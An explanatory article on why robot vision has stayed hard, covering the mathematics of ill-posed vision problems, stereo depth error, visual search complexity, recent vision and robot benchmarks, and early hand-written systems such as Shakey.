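# Robot vision: why it stayed hard, and whether deep learning on large datasets has solved it

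## What robot perception is, and what solving it would mean

Robot perception means turning sensor readings into the information a robot needs to act: what is present, where it is, and where the robot itself is. Most readings come from cameras and distance sensors. Researchers have studied the problem since the 1960s, but for much of that time their programs worked only in rooms prepared for the robot.

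A wheeled robot with one arm has to clear a mug from a cluttered kitchen table. Its camera produces a grid of coloured pixels, and nothing in the grid marks where the mug stops and the newspaper behind it begins. The robot's software has to work out which pixels belong to the mug, which is called segmentation. It also needs the distance to the mug and everything around it, usually as a depth map, an image in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour. To grasp the mug, it needs the mug's pose, meaning its position and orientation. For a rigid object, pose takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, and if they are wrong, the gripper will close on air or knock the mug over. The robot must also know where it is relative to the table and which space is empty, so that its arm can move without hitting a wine glass.

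In *Deep Perception for Manipulation*, a university lecture, Huang (2026) adds to this list an object's friction and mass, the way a cabinet door opens, and the force the robot should use. Some sensors make parts of the job easier. Lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses, and is accurate to about a centimetre according to *Robot sensing systems*, a reference page from the engineers' association IEEE. Sensors inside the robot measure the angle of each joint and the force at the wrist, so the robot doesn't need a camera to work out how its arm is bent.

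A program that labels photographs has an easier task. Given a picture of the same table, it can correctly output "mug" without estimating distance. If it outputs "bowl", the only result is a wrong label, whereas a robot acts on what it sees. *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* (Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues, 2018) puts this difference at the centre of its account. A robot does have the advantage that it can move to get a better view. *Overview of Robot Perception* (Zhu, 2021) cites a 1960s experiment by the psychologist James Gibson in which people had to find a particular object among irregular shapes. They succeeded 49% of the time from one still image, 72% when they watched the shapes move, and 99% when they could interact with them.

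### From hand-written rules to learned policies

The difficulty of robot perception depends on the place. In a structured environment, people have arranged the objects, light and layout to suit the robot. An unstructured environment is one that nobody has arranged for the robot, where all three vary without warning. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research organisation Epoch AI, contrasts factories with homes. Engineers can design a factory around its robots and keep it stable, but people at home buy new pans, change the duvet and move the furniture. Most places fall somewhere in between. In a warehouse, for example, a robot may encounter thousands of different products, but the shelf and the camera stay where they are.

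In hand-written, or rule-based, vision, people choose the program's rules, features and thresholds. To find the mug, a programmer might write rules that detect sharp changes in brightness, join them into curves, and label an ellipse of about the right size as the rim. This can work very well on a bare table under a fixed lamp. But a patterned tablecloth adds hundreds of sharp brightness changes unrelated to the mug, and a plate also looks like an ellipse from most angles. The programmer can add rules for tablecloths and plates, but no one can list in advance every complication that a kitchen might present.

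Learned vision replaces those rules with a neural network. A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the output on. At first the weights are random and the output is useless. Training corrects them with a dataset, a large collection of examples that usually come with the right answers, such as photographs in which people have outlined every mug. For each example x with answer y, the training program measures the error J and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

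θ ← θ − η ∇J(θ; x, y)

Here θ stands for all the weights, ∇J for the slope of the error with respect to them, and η for the step size. After millions of such steps, the numbers that the inner layers compute from an image form a learned visual representation, which later stages use in place of hand-chosen features. The weak point is now the data, because a network can fail under distribution shift, when conditions in use differ from those in its training examples.

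Most robot builders now rely on pretraining, which means training a network on a large general dataset before adapting it to a particular task with their own data. A network pretrained on a huge number of pictures should need fewer pictures of a particular kitchen than one that starts from random weights.

So far the network only describes the scene, and something else must determine how the robot moves. Huang distinguishes modular systems from end-to-end ones. In a modular system, perception produces an explicit description, such as the mug's pose, and a separate planner works out the motion. In an end-to-end system, one network goes from image to movement, and any description of the scene stays implicit in its internal values. The program that maps what a robot senses to what it does next is called its policy, and today it is usually a neural network. The end-to-end design removes a lot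 of manual engineering, but it makes it harder to judge whether vision is solved. When the arm misses the mug, there may be no depth map or pose to inspect, so it's hard to tell whether the estimate was wrong or the movement was clumsy.

Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which engineers make by taking a pretrained image-and-text model and training it further on recordings of robots at work. People often produce these recordings by teleoperation, controlling the robot while seeing through its sensors. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) formally describes a policy that receives images from several cameras, the state of the robot's joints and an instruction in words, and predicts a "chunk" of upcoming actions. Systems differ in how they turn the network's output into motion. According to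 *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), OpenVLA divides each dimension of movement into discrete steps and predicts them one after another, much as a language model predicts words. Another system, π0, adds a second network, the "action expert", which generates continuous movements.

### Three readings of "solved"

People often mean different things when they call robot vision solved or unsolved. "Solved" may mean that models match people on image benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions about pictures. It may also mean that a robot does its task reliably in places it has never been, or that it does so with errors rare enough for its owner to leave it unattended. The evidence is quite different for each meaning.

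On image benchmarks, the best models are close to people and sometimes ahead. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that people find easy, more than half of them with images. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Individual human raters got 90.8% on the subset they attempted, which if anything overstates human accuracy, since the exam kept only questions that at least three of four raters had solved. But across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, most often by getting a position, direction or count wrong. Several models, for example, failed to count the coffee mugs in the foreground that had no steam rising from them.

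Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, found a much larger gap. They collected 2,876 visual questions that three people had each answered correctly. The best of eight models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of them within three tries, and no model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. These scores exaggerate how often a model would fail on an ordinary picture, because Su and colleagues had removed questions that models already answered easily. But the models still fail on many pictures that people find easy, and a robot has to handle whatever its camera sees.

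In September 2026 Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that the robots had never entered, on three jobs: tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) reports that the robots completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, while a version without pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9%. Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) gives the same comparison. Under the strict scoring described in 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, tidying counted only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys, and a single safety intervention by a person made the trial a failure. Figure had trained the robots on the same three jobs elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new to them.

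Simulated tests show a similar spread. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* cites a Stanford report in which the top method reached 89.4% on RLBench's controlled tasks, while the top team on BEHAVIOR-1K, which covers 1,000 realistic household activities, fully completed 12.4%.

A model that answers questions about pictures well does not necessarily control a robot well. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.8% on single tries in *Humanity's First Exam*. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the same model control simulated robot arms through 42 tasks. It succeeded in 22.48% of trials, more than any of the 40 public robot policies on that benchmark, but reached only 4% on the tasks that demand precision. Vision may not account for the whole drop. The model received three camera views and no depth measurements, and Zhang and colleagues could not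 separate errors of perception from missing physical knowledge or limits of the control interface.

Working unattended is the most demanding standard, and a few robots in narrow jobs already meet it. Based on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain estimate that warehouse picking is more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. They also describe a robot from DYNA Robotics that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. About five badly folded napkins hardly matter, but five misjudged pedestrians would end a trial. No single success rate can define this standard, because it depends on how serious an error is and whether the robot detects it. Amazon's warehouse arm Vulcan, for example, requests human help when it can't handle an item, which is far less serious than breaking it.

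### How small errors add up

A benchmark scores each answer separately, but a robot needs many correct answers in a row to finish a job. If a job takes n judgements, each correct with probability p, and one mistake ruins it, the chance of success is pⁿ, assuming independent errors. If clearing the table takes 20 judgements about what to grasp, where it is and what is in the way, the chance of success is p²⁰.

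| Accuracy of each judgement | Success over 20 judgements | Failed jobs per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 642 |
| 99% | 82% | 182 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 20 |
| 99.95% | 99% | 10 |

A vision system with 99% accuracy would top many leaderboards, but it would fail at this job almost one time in five. To get the job right 99% of the time, the robot can make at most about one wrong judgement in 2,000. When errors are rare, the job's failure rate is roughly the number of judgements times the error rate of each, so a job with twice as many judgements needs about half the error rate to be equally reliable.

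The weak assumption here is independence, which can be checked against the results of Kelly and colleagues. They asked each model four closely related versions of a question, four times each, and counted a success only if all 16 answers were right. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, got 97.8% of single answers right. If its answers were independent, all 16 would be right about 70% of the time, but the actual rate was 92.4%, because the model tended to fail the same question repeatedly and get the others right every time. Among the leading models, though, failures were close to independent from one version of a question to another.

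If a robot's errors follow the same pattern, they are bunched together, so more jobs finish without a mistake than the table suggests. Bunching also makes a second look less useful. If the robot noticed every mistake and each new look were an independent chance, one retry would raise accuracy at each step from 99% to 99.99%, and the 20-step job would succeed 99.8% of the time. But if the same glare on the same mug produces the same wrong answer, retrying doesn't help and success stays at 82%. Moving the camera may help because it changes the image.

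### From 1963 to 2026

Robot vision began at MIT with Lawrence Roberts's 1963 thesis, which treated images as projections of three-dimensional scenes. In 1966 Seymour Papert led MIT's Summer Vision Project, which underestimated the difficulty of the problem, according to University of Illinois lecture notes. That year the Stanford Research Institute began work on Shakey, which Stanford News (2019) calls the first mobile robot that could perceive its surroundings and reason about its actions. Shakey had a television camera and whisker-like feelers (Stanford Magazine, *Stanford's Robotic History*), and the project ran until 1972. Researchers took robot vision outdoors in the 1980s, and by the decade's end a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University could steer a van. Driverless cars finished a desert race in 2005 and a course through mock city streets in 2007. In 2012 a neural network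 won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and learned vision displaced most hand-written programs over the following years. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) arrived in 2023 with Google DeepMind's RT-2. In September 2026, the month of Figure's 30-home test, *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT Astra to direct a humanoid robot as it tidied a kitchen it had never seen, with no training for that room.

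Several kinds of evidence help show how far robot perception has come. Theoretical results establish which facts about a scene no program can recover from a single image. Case reports describe what one machine did in one place, and are often written by the people who built it. Competitions give many systems the same test, so their scores can be compared, at least on that test. Training experiments vary the data and measure how much the robot improves. Perturbation experiments leave the trained model unchanged but move the camera, dim the light or rearrange the scene. Other experiments try to identify which stage fails, for instance by replacing the robot's own vision with correct information about the scene, called ground-truth perception. Records from cars, warehouses, farms and homes show how many failures occur in ordinary use.

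## Theory: why an image does not determine the scene

A camera image lacks some of the information a robot needs, and no program, whether hand-written or a neural network, can recover it from the pixels alone. The missing information has to come from another measurement or from an assumption about what the world is usually like.

### Size and distance

The simplest model of a camera is a pinhole. Light from each point in the scene passes in a straight line through a tiny hole and lands on a sensor. Measure a point's position from the hole, with Z as its distance straight ahead, X its distance to the side and Y its height. Similar triangles then give its position in the image:

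x = fX/Z, y = fY/Z

Here f is the focal length, the distance from the hole to the sensor, measured in pixels. A point in the scene has three coordinates but its image has only two, so each pixel gives a direction but no distance. With f = 600 pixels, a mug 8 cm wide at half a metre covers 600 × 0.08/0.5 = 96 pixels, and so does a saucepan 16 cm wide at one metre. If X, Y and Z all grow by the same factor, the factor cancels, so a doll's kitchen seen from close up can make the same picture as a real one.

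A robot that drives past the table and takes more pictures can work out the shape of the scene but not its size. A scene half as large, filmed by a camera that moved half as far, would produce the same series of images. To find the size, the robot needs at least one known length, such as the distance its wheels have rolled.

A program can also estimate distance by assuming an object's width. If it recognises a mug that spans 96 pixels and assumes that mugs are 8 cm wide, it will calculate that the mug is half a metre away. But if the object is a 6 cm espresso cup, it is 37.5 cm away, and the gripper will reach 12.5 cm too far.

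### Paint, shadow and slope

Brightness is ambiguous in a similar way. For a matt surface, the brightness I at a pixel is roughly the surface's reflectance R, the share of light it sends back, times the illumination L that falls on it:

I = R × L

A pixel's brightness is the amount of light reaching the surface multiplied by the fraction the surface reflects, so each pixel gives one equation with two unknowns. A white napkin in shade that reflects 80% of the 100 units of light reaching it has a brightness of 80. So does a dark grey napkin in sunlight that reflects 20% of 400 units. A dark patch on the table may therefore be paint or shadow. A programmer might assume that illumination changes gradually and paint abruptly, which works for the soft shadows under a ceiling lamp but fails when low sun casts the crisp shadow of a chair across the floor.

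Slope affects brightness too. A matt surface turned 60 degrees away from a lamp receives half as much light per unit of area as one that faces it, so it looks like a surface that faces the lamp but has darker paint. *Ill-Posed Problems in Early Vision* (Bertero, Poggio and Torre, 1988) analysed "shape from shading", which means working out a surface's slope from its brightness. Even if the program knows the paint and the lamp exactly, it has only one brightness value at each point from which to find two slopes, one in each direction. Three photographs taken from the same position, each under a different lamp, can determine both slopes. An engineer can arrange that in a factory, but a robot in a kitchen usually has to work with the lamps already there.

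### Ill-posed problems and the assumptions that tame them

Poggio and Torre (1984), in *Ill-Posed Problems and Regularization Analysis in Early Vision*, described the first stage of vision as "inverse optics". Optics predicts the image that a known scene will produce, and vision has to work backwards from the image to the scene. Poggio and Torre connected this to the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard's definition of a well-posed problem. A problem is well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and depends continuously on the data, so that the error in the answer shrinks to zero as the error in the data does. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed.

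The mug and saucepan example violates the condition that a problem have only one solution, and edge detection violates the continuity condition, because a tiny change in the image can greatly change the result. To find the rim of a mug, a program measures how steeply brightness changes across the image by taking its derivative. Bertero and colleagues add a faint ripple, ε sin(Ωx), to the brightness. The ripple's height is only ε, but its slope reaches εΩ. If ε is 0.001 and Ω is 1,000, noise too faint to notice changes the measured slope by as much as 1. Bertero and colleagues say that most problems in early vision are only mildly ill-posed, so a camera with less noise gives noticeably better answers. In severely ill-posed problems, even a huge reduction in noise barely helps.

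The general remedy is regularization, which means adding an assumption that favours some solutions over others. In the version that the Russian mathematician Andrey Tikhonov developed, the program chooses the scene z that minimises

‖Az − y‖² + λ‖Pz‖²

Here y is the data the camera recorded and A is the process that turns a scene into data, so the first term measures how badly a proposed scene fits the data. P measures how far the scene departs from the assumption, such as how rough its surfaces are. The number λ sets the weight of the assumption relative to the data.

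Take two neighbouring pixels on a flat tabletop, with noisy depth readings of 100 cm and 103 cm. Let the assumption be that neighbours have equal depth, and set λ to 1. The program then minimises

(z₁ − 100)² + (z₂ − 103)² + (z₁ − z₂)²

The formula gives 101 cm and 102 cm, which is closer to flat, as it should be. If one pixel falls on the mug, at 50 cm, and its neighbour falls on the wall behind, at 80 cm, the same formula gives 60 cm and 70 cm. Both original readings were right, but the program has replaced them with two points in the empty air between the mug and the wall.

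Bertero and colleagues point out that assuming smoothness everywhere gives physically wrong answers, because depth jumps at edges and each of two cameras sees some surfaces hidden from the other. This matters a great deal for a robot that has to grasp objects, since objects have edges. They also warn that regularization "cannot produce new information". The assumption has to come from knowledge of the physical world, because the mathematics works equally well with a bad one. Where possible, they prefer to collect more data, for example from extra views or a moving camera.

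Marroquin, Mitter and Poggio (1987), in *Probabilistic Solution of Ill-Posed Problems in Computational Vision*, recast such assumptions as probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a scene given an image is proportional to the probability of the image given the scene, times the probability of the scene before anyone looks:

P(scene | image) ∝ P(image | scene) × P(scene)

This is more flexible than always requiring smoothness. P(scene) can make smooth surfaces likely while still allowing an occasional jump, but someone has to supply those probabilities.

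Some apparent ambiguities come from the way people set up the problem. Optical flow, the movement of each point across the image, is an example. Assuming only that a point keeps its brightness as it moves gives one equation for two unknowns, the point's horizontal and vertical speeds. Bertero and colleagues instead assume that the brightness gradient, the direction and steepness of the change in brightness around the point, stays the same. That gives two equations, which a program can usually solve. The result approximates the true movement and becomes unreliable where the brightness pattern has too little curvature, as along a straight edge.

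### What a second camera adds

Stereo vision replaces an assumption about size with a measured length. Put two identical cameras side by side, a distance B apart, called the baseline. If a point appears at x = fX/Z in the left image, it appears at f(X − B)/Z in the right one. Subtracting gives the disparity d, the shift between the two images:

d = fB/Z, so Z = fB/d

The program knows f and B and measures d, so it can calculate the distance. To see how an error in d affects the result, differentiate Z with respect to d and substitute fB/Z for d. Ignoring the sign, this gives

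ΔZ = Z²Δd/(fB)

where Δd is the matching error, in pixels. Jiang, Holzel and colleagues (2026), in *Fisheye Stereo Vision*, derive the same formula and extend it to wide-angle lenses. The error grows with the square of the distance. For a small stereo camera with f = 600 pixels, a baseline of 5 cm and a matching error of a quarter of a pixel, it works out as follows.

| Distance | Disparity | Depth error |
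|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 60 pixels | 2 mm |
| 2 m | 15 pixels | 33 mm |
| 10 m | 3 pixels | 0.8 m |

An error of 2 mm is small enough for grasping a mug. An error of 33 mm is almost half the mug's width, so the robot should drive closer before it reaches. At 10 m the camera can show that there is a table ahead, but not exactly where it stands. A student exercise at FAU, a German university, uses a standard of 1% error. To meet that standard at 10 m, the program would have to match points to within 0.03 of a pixel.

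A wider baseline reduces the depth error. Jiang and colleagues give an example with cameras one metre apart, a focal length of 1,222 pixels and a matching error of 0.2 pixels. The formula then gives an error of only 1.6 cm for a point 10 m straight ahead. But a metre is too wide for most household robots, and wind or vibration can shift widely spaced cameras out of alignment. Jiang and colleagues work for NODAR, which sells software meant to correct this misalignment continuously, and they calculated their numbers rather than measuring them on the road.

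The formula also works only if the program has matched the right points. There may be nothing to match on a blank wall, and several equally good candidates on a striped tablecloth. If the program picks the wrong stripe and is off by 5 pixels at a true distance of 2 m, it calculates 3 m. Reducing Δd doesn't fix this error, because the program has compared two different points. Lidar avoids the matching problem, although depth sensors can still fail on surfaces such as glass.

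### How hard it is to search an image

Even with perfect depth measurements, a robot still has to find the mug among everything else. In *Analyzing vision at the complexity level* (1990), the Canadian computer scientist John Tsotsos argued that visual search in general is intractable, meaning that computing time grows too quickly with image size for any real machine. He had published a proof in *The Complexity of Perceptual Search Tasks* (1989).

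The proof concerns visual match, the task of deciding whether a target pattern appears somewhere in a noisy image. *Tractable Cognition* (van Rooij, 2003) explains it with small grey pictures. For each pixel, the program multiplies the brightness values of the image and the target to get a correlation, and subtracts them to get a difference. It then has to decide whether some set of pixels has a total correlation above one threshold and a total difference below another. The set can leave pixels out, since noise or another object may have spoiled them, and the pixels in it don't have to be adjacent.

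An image with P pixels contains 2^P such sets. For an image of 10 by 10 pixels, that is about 10³⁰, far too many to try one by one. In *A New Proof of the NP-Completeness of Visual Match*, Rensink (1989) shows that any case of a puzzle called Knapsack can be turned into a case of visual match. In Knapsack, each item has a value and a size, and the question is whether some selection of items fits in the bag and is valuable enough. Rensink turns each item into a pixel, using the item's value as the correlation and its size as the difference. A fast method for every case of visual match would therefore solve every case of Knapsack quickly too. Knapsack is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds answers quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

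The result depends on strong assumptions. It concerns the worst case of a purely "bottom-up" search, in which the program may test whether a set of pixels matches the target but may not use knowledge of the target to decide which sets to test. Tsotsos also proved that if the program can use such knowledge, the time grows only in proportion to the number of items in the display. A robot that knows the mug's size and shape can ignore scattered sets of pixels and test one compact region after another.

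Weaker knowledge helps too. In *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* (2017), Tsotsos notes that most objects occupy one connected part of an image. If a program considers only compact regions, their number grows as P^1.5. For the 100-pixel image, the program would consider on the order of 1,000 regions instead of 10³⁰ sets of pixels.

*Unbounded visual search is not both biologically plausible and NP-Complete* (Kube, 1991) raised a serious objection to the original result soon after it appeared. Knapsack is hard only when the numbers in it can be enormous. If they are small, a program can fill in a table of the best value for each total size, and the work grows with the number of items times the size limit. An ordinary grey image has 256 brightness levels, so differences across 100 pixels add up to at most 25,500. The table then needs about 2.5 million entries, which a laptop can fill in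 a moment.

Tsotsos accepts that such methods exist, but replies that they have no counterpart in the brain and don't match the time people take. This reply defends the result as a claim about brains, which he concedes is a non-standard use of complexity theory. The objection is much more damaging for robots, since a robot builder can use any method that works. The comparison between searching with and without knowledge of the target is still useful, and again that knowledge has to come from outside the image.

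### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec, who had built a camera-guided cart in the 1970s, pointed to the same difficulty in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. This contrast is now known as Moravec's paradox.

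Hans Moravec gave an evolutionary explanation for why people find seeing easy and reasoning hard. The large sensory and motor areas of the brain hold a billion years of experience of the world, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people have had little time to get good at it.

If this is right, older skills should be harder to build, but the record is mixed. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay on the website normaltech.ai, notes that object recognition, a very old skill, improved dramatically around 2012. The main ideas behind deep learning already existed when Moravec wrote, and the essay attributes the delay to a lack of computing power. Reasoning also proved harder than he thought. He praised STRIPS, a planning program that could work out how to stack blocks, but such programs failed outside small worlds with complete rules.

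The essay also objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring how bright an image is, or tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving these out makes it seem that whatever is easy for people is hard for machines.

That is a good argument against treating the paradox as a law, but the essay goes too far in treating computer vision as a hard problem that has been solved. Recognising objects is only one part of vision. GPT-6 Astra did very well on *Humanity's First Exam* but failed most of its trials with simulated robot arms. That gap fits Moravec's observation, whether or not his explanation is right.

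Missing information explains much of the pattern without reference to evolution. A checkers program receives the complete position and rules, while a vision program receives an image that many different scenes could have produced. Reasoning also gets harder in open-ended situations because the program doesn't have all the facts. Moravec was probably right that animals inherit a good deal of useful knowledge about the world, but the time that knowledge took to evolve is a poor guide to how much data or computing power a machine needs.

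### Writing the assumptions down or learning them

Animals find food and avoid obstacles using images with the same ambiguities, helped by movement and their other senses. So some assumptions must resolve the ambiguities well enough for those tasks. The mathematics doesn't identify all of these assumptions or establish whether a programmer could ever write them down.

A program might learn them instead. Poggio and Hurlbert (1984), in *Associative Learning of Standard Regularizing Operators in Early Vision*, showed how this could work for the simplest kind of regularization, in which both terms of Tikhonov's formula are squares, as above. The solution is then always a fixed matrix S times the data, z = Sy. For the two neighbouring pixels, S replaces each depth with two thirds of its own reading plus one third of its neighbour's. Given the two pairs of readings from the tabletop and the mug,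 along with the smoothed answers, a program can solve for these fractions directly, without the formula.

In practice, the examples would contain true depths instead of smoothed ones, and the program would find the matrix that fits them best. The assumption about smoothness would then come from the data, and nobody would have to state it. But a matrix scales large and small differences by the same factor. If it shrinks a 3 cm difference on the tabletop to 1 cm, it must also shrink the 30 cm jump behind the mug to 10 cm. To flatten the table and keep the mug's edge, the program needs a non-linear rule, which a neural network can learn. Poggio and Hurlbert discussed non-linear versions too, but warned that the matrices could be too large to be of much practical use.

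Learning doesn't remove the ambiguity. A network that has only seen ordinary mugs may misjudge the espresso cup for the same reason the hand-written rule did. These results also don't establish how many examples a network needs, or how often a real kitchen contains a case that its examples don't cover. Answering those questions takes experiments. The first people to build seeing robots had neither the data nor the computers to try learning on any scale, so they wrote their assumptions by hand and arranged the room to make them true.

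## Case reports: hand-written vision in prepared rooms, 1963 to 1979

Lawrence Roberts's program at MIT worked out the shapes and positions of flat-faced blocks from photographs. Roberts (1963), in *Machine perception of three-dimensional solids*, assumed that every object was a cube, a wedge or a six-sided prism, or several of these joined together. The program looked for points where an edge probably passed, fitted straight lines to them, then rotated and projected its stored models until one matched the lines (Brice and Fennema, 1970, *Scene Analysis Using Regions*).

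The edge finder named after Roberts compares diagonally opposite pixels. If a block of four pixels has brightness a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the strength of the edge is

√((a − d)² + (b − c)²)

On an evenly painted face, all four numbers are nearly equal, so the result is close to zero. Where a face of brightness 200 meets one of brightness 60, the result is about 198. Printing on a box would also give high values, so the method suits plain blocks.

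### Line drawings

Many researchers after Roberts started from a clean line drawing and tried to work out which faces belonged to the same object. Guzman-Arenas, in *Computer Recognition of Three-Dimensional Objects in a Visual Scene*, developed methods for dividing a scene into separate objects. Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, explain how his program, SEE, used the points where lines meet. Three lines that meet like the letter Y usually mark a corner of one block, so the program linked the three faces around that point. A T usually means that one object's edge disappears behind another object, so the program treated it as evidence against a link. From one drawing with 30 corners and 13 regions, SEE correctly assembled four blocks.

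These rules have exceptions. In a concave corner, such as where a box stands against a wall, the three faces around a Y may belong to different objects. Minsky and Papert point out that a drawing with n regions could always show n separate objects, and that SEE contained no information about which shapes were plausible.

David Huffman and Max Clowes independently replaced such rules of thumb with geometry. They gave each line one of four labels: convex, concave, or one of two for an edge that hides a surface, depending on which side the hidden surface is on. If at most three faces meet at any corner, there are 208 ways to label the lines at a single junction, but real solids can produce only 18 of them. A line must also have the same label at both ends, which rules out many more combinations. In 1972 David Waltz added shadows and cracks, along with a procedure that repeatedly crossed out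 any label that no neighbouring junction could match. Shadows often made the answer more certain, because they gave the program more lines to check against each other.

All this depends on having the right lines. Brice and Fennema found that real pictures contained many false boundaries, caused by lens distortion, uneven light, reflections, noise and flaws in the paint. Missing lines are just as harmful. If the edge finder misses one arm of a Y junction, the program treats the junction as an L, which has a different list of possible labels.

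### The Summer Vision Project

In *The Summer Vision Project*, an MIT memo dated 7 July 1966, Papert (1966) proposed using the laboratory's summer workers in "the construction of a significant part of a visual system". He divided the work among 11 named people, with Gerald Sussman coordinating the meetings. The memo is the source of a popular legend that an MIT professor once told an undergraduate to solve computer vision over the summer.

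The program would first divide a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", then describe the regions, and finally name the objects by matching them with a vocabulary of known ones. The goal for July covered only non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders with uniform faces, on a plain background. In August the group would move on to patterned objects, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then to tools and cups.

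Turk (2016), in *50 years of computer vision*, calls the legend only partially true. Marvin Minsky, who worked with Papert, told him that the group was not so naive and that it put Sussman, an undergraduate, in charge for a fresh perspective. Turk adds that the memo describes a specific early project, not object recognition in general. That's a little generous, since naming objects was the final goal and the plan called for work on cups within two months. Leslie Lamport, one of the 11, recalls in *Summer Vision Programs* that he wrote Lisp code for the project, so at least some of the work got done. But the memo is only a plan, so it doesn't show how far the group got.

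### Shakey

When planning Shakey, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) team decided against extensive research on vision. It thought existing methods "more than adequate" for an environment rich enough to test its planning programs. Later it described its first step towards general vision as "very small indeed" (reports reprinted in Nilsson, 1984, *Shakey the Robot*).

Shakey's team made its own boxes and wedges and painted them red, grey or white. Black would have given stronger contrast, but the robot's range finder needed reflected light. Red looked dark to the television camera but still reflected enough light for the range finder. Regularly spaced fluorescent lamps and pale walls removed nearly all shadows, and the brightest part of the computer room got only two and a half times as much light as the darkest. The team also chose floor tiles with no markings the camera could detect and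 put dark moulding along the bottom of the walls.

Shakey had a stored map of the rooms. Its object finder, LOBLOC, measured the exact position of a box whose rough position was already stored. It worked only if the robot and the box were in the same room and the robot's estimate of its own position relative to the walls was accurate to within about a foot. The box also had to be small and unobstructed enough that at least two of its lower corners, and preferably three, were in view.

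LOBLOC pointed the camera at the place where it expected the box and took a picture with only 60 lines. Using the map, it calculated where the wall met the floor in the picture and erased everything above that line, including door frames and skirting boards that could have caused errors. This is why the robot needed to know its position. If the estimate was far enough off, the program would erase part of the box or leave part of the wall.

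Next it divided the rest of the picture into patches of equal brightness and merged those that seemed to belong to the same surface, using two rules that Brice and Fennema describe. Part of a boundary is "weak" if the brightness on its two sides differs by less than a threshold. The first rule merges two patches if

W/P > θ₁

where W is the length of weak boundary between them and P is the smaller of their two perimeters. The second rule merges them if

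W/I > θ₂

where I is the full length of the boundary they share. In Brice and Fennema's examples, the threshold for weakness was 2 on a scale of 16 grey levels, θ₁ was 0.45 and θ₂ was 0.75. Suppose a patch with a perimeter of 20 shares a boundary of 10 with a larger patch, and 8 of that is weak. The first rule gives 8/20 = 0.4, so the patches stay separate, but the second gives 8/10 = 0.8 and merges them. Used alone, the second rule wiped out almost all the regions, so the program applied the first rule first. The best threshold for weakness also depended on the camera.

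To find the floor, LOBLOC discarded any region smaller than four cells of the picture and scored the rest on area, average brightness, how low they reached in the picture, and perimeter squared divided by area. This last number, a measure of shape, is 16 for a square and rises as the outline gets longer or more ragged. LOBLOC labeled the region with the best total score as the floor.

The program then chose one of the regions bordering the floor as a face of the box, preferring large regions near the centre of the picture. It chose a second face in much the same way. It then followed the boundary between these faces and the floor, took the lowest point as the middle corner, and fitted straight lines to find the corners on either side.

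At this stage the program had only the direction of each corner from the camera. To calculate a distance, it treated the box as standing on the floor. A point on the floor at an angle α below the horizontal, seen from a camera at height h, is h/tan α away. For a camera 1.2 m up and a corner 30 degrees down, that is 2.08 m. But if the box were on a platform 30 cm high, the corner would be only 1.56 m away, and the robot would reach it about half a metre short of the calculated distance.

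Another routine checked whether Shakey's path was clear. It examined only the strip of floor ahead and used Roberts's edge finder to look for changes in brightness, on the assumption that an empty floor looks even. The team had chosen floor tiles with no visible markings, so they were surprised when the camera, pointed steeply downwards, picked up texture in the tiles and the routine raised false alarms.

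The team could solve this problem by ignoring short edges, but shadows and reflections still caused false alarms. The team blamed "the failure of simple criteria to cope with the variety of circumstances" and thought only a more thorough analysis of the scene would solve some of these problems. Similarly, when the dark moulding was reflected in the floor, Brice and Fennema's program labelled the reflection an unknown object.

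Richard Duda, a member of the team, designed a more thorough analysis. His program would score each region against 14 possible names, such as floor, door or doorknob, and rule out impossible combinations using a table of which kinds of region can border each other. Ten regions can be named in about 289 billion ways, so the program would search for the best allowed combination without trying them all. In Duda's example, choosing names by score alone would have misnamed half the regions. But he had invented the scores, and the team had not yet written programs to measure them in real pictures. The method also assumed that the merging rules had found the right regions, and Duda knew of no obvious way to detect a wrong one.

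### An office and a laboratory for Mars rocks

By 1972, researchers at SRI thought that working in prepared rooms had led them in the wrong direction. Hart, Fikes and colleagues (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argued that trying to describe simple blocks completely had been "largely self defeating", because the resulting methods didn't extend to richer places. A program has little except outline to distinguish a plain block, but in an office it could also use colour, height and what an object stands on.

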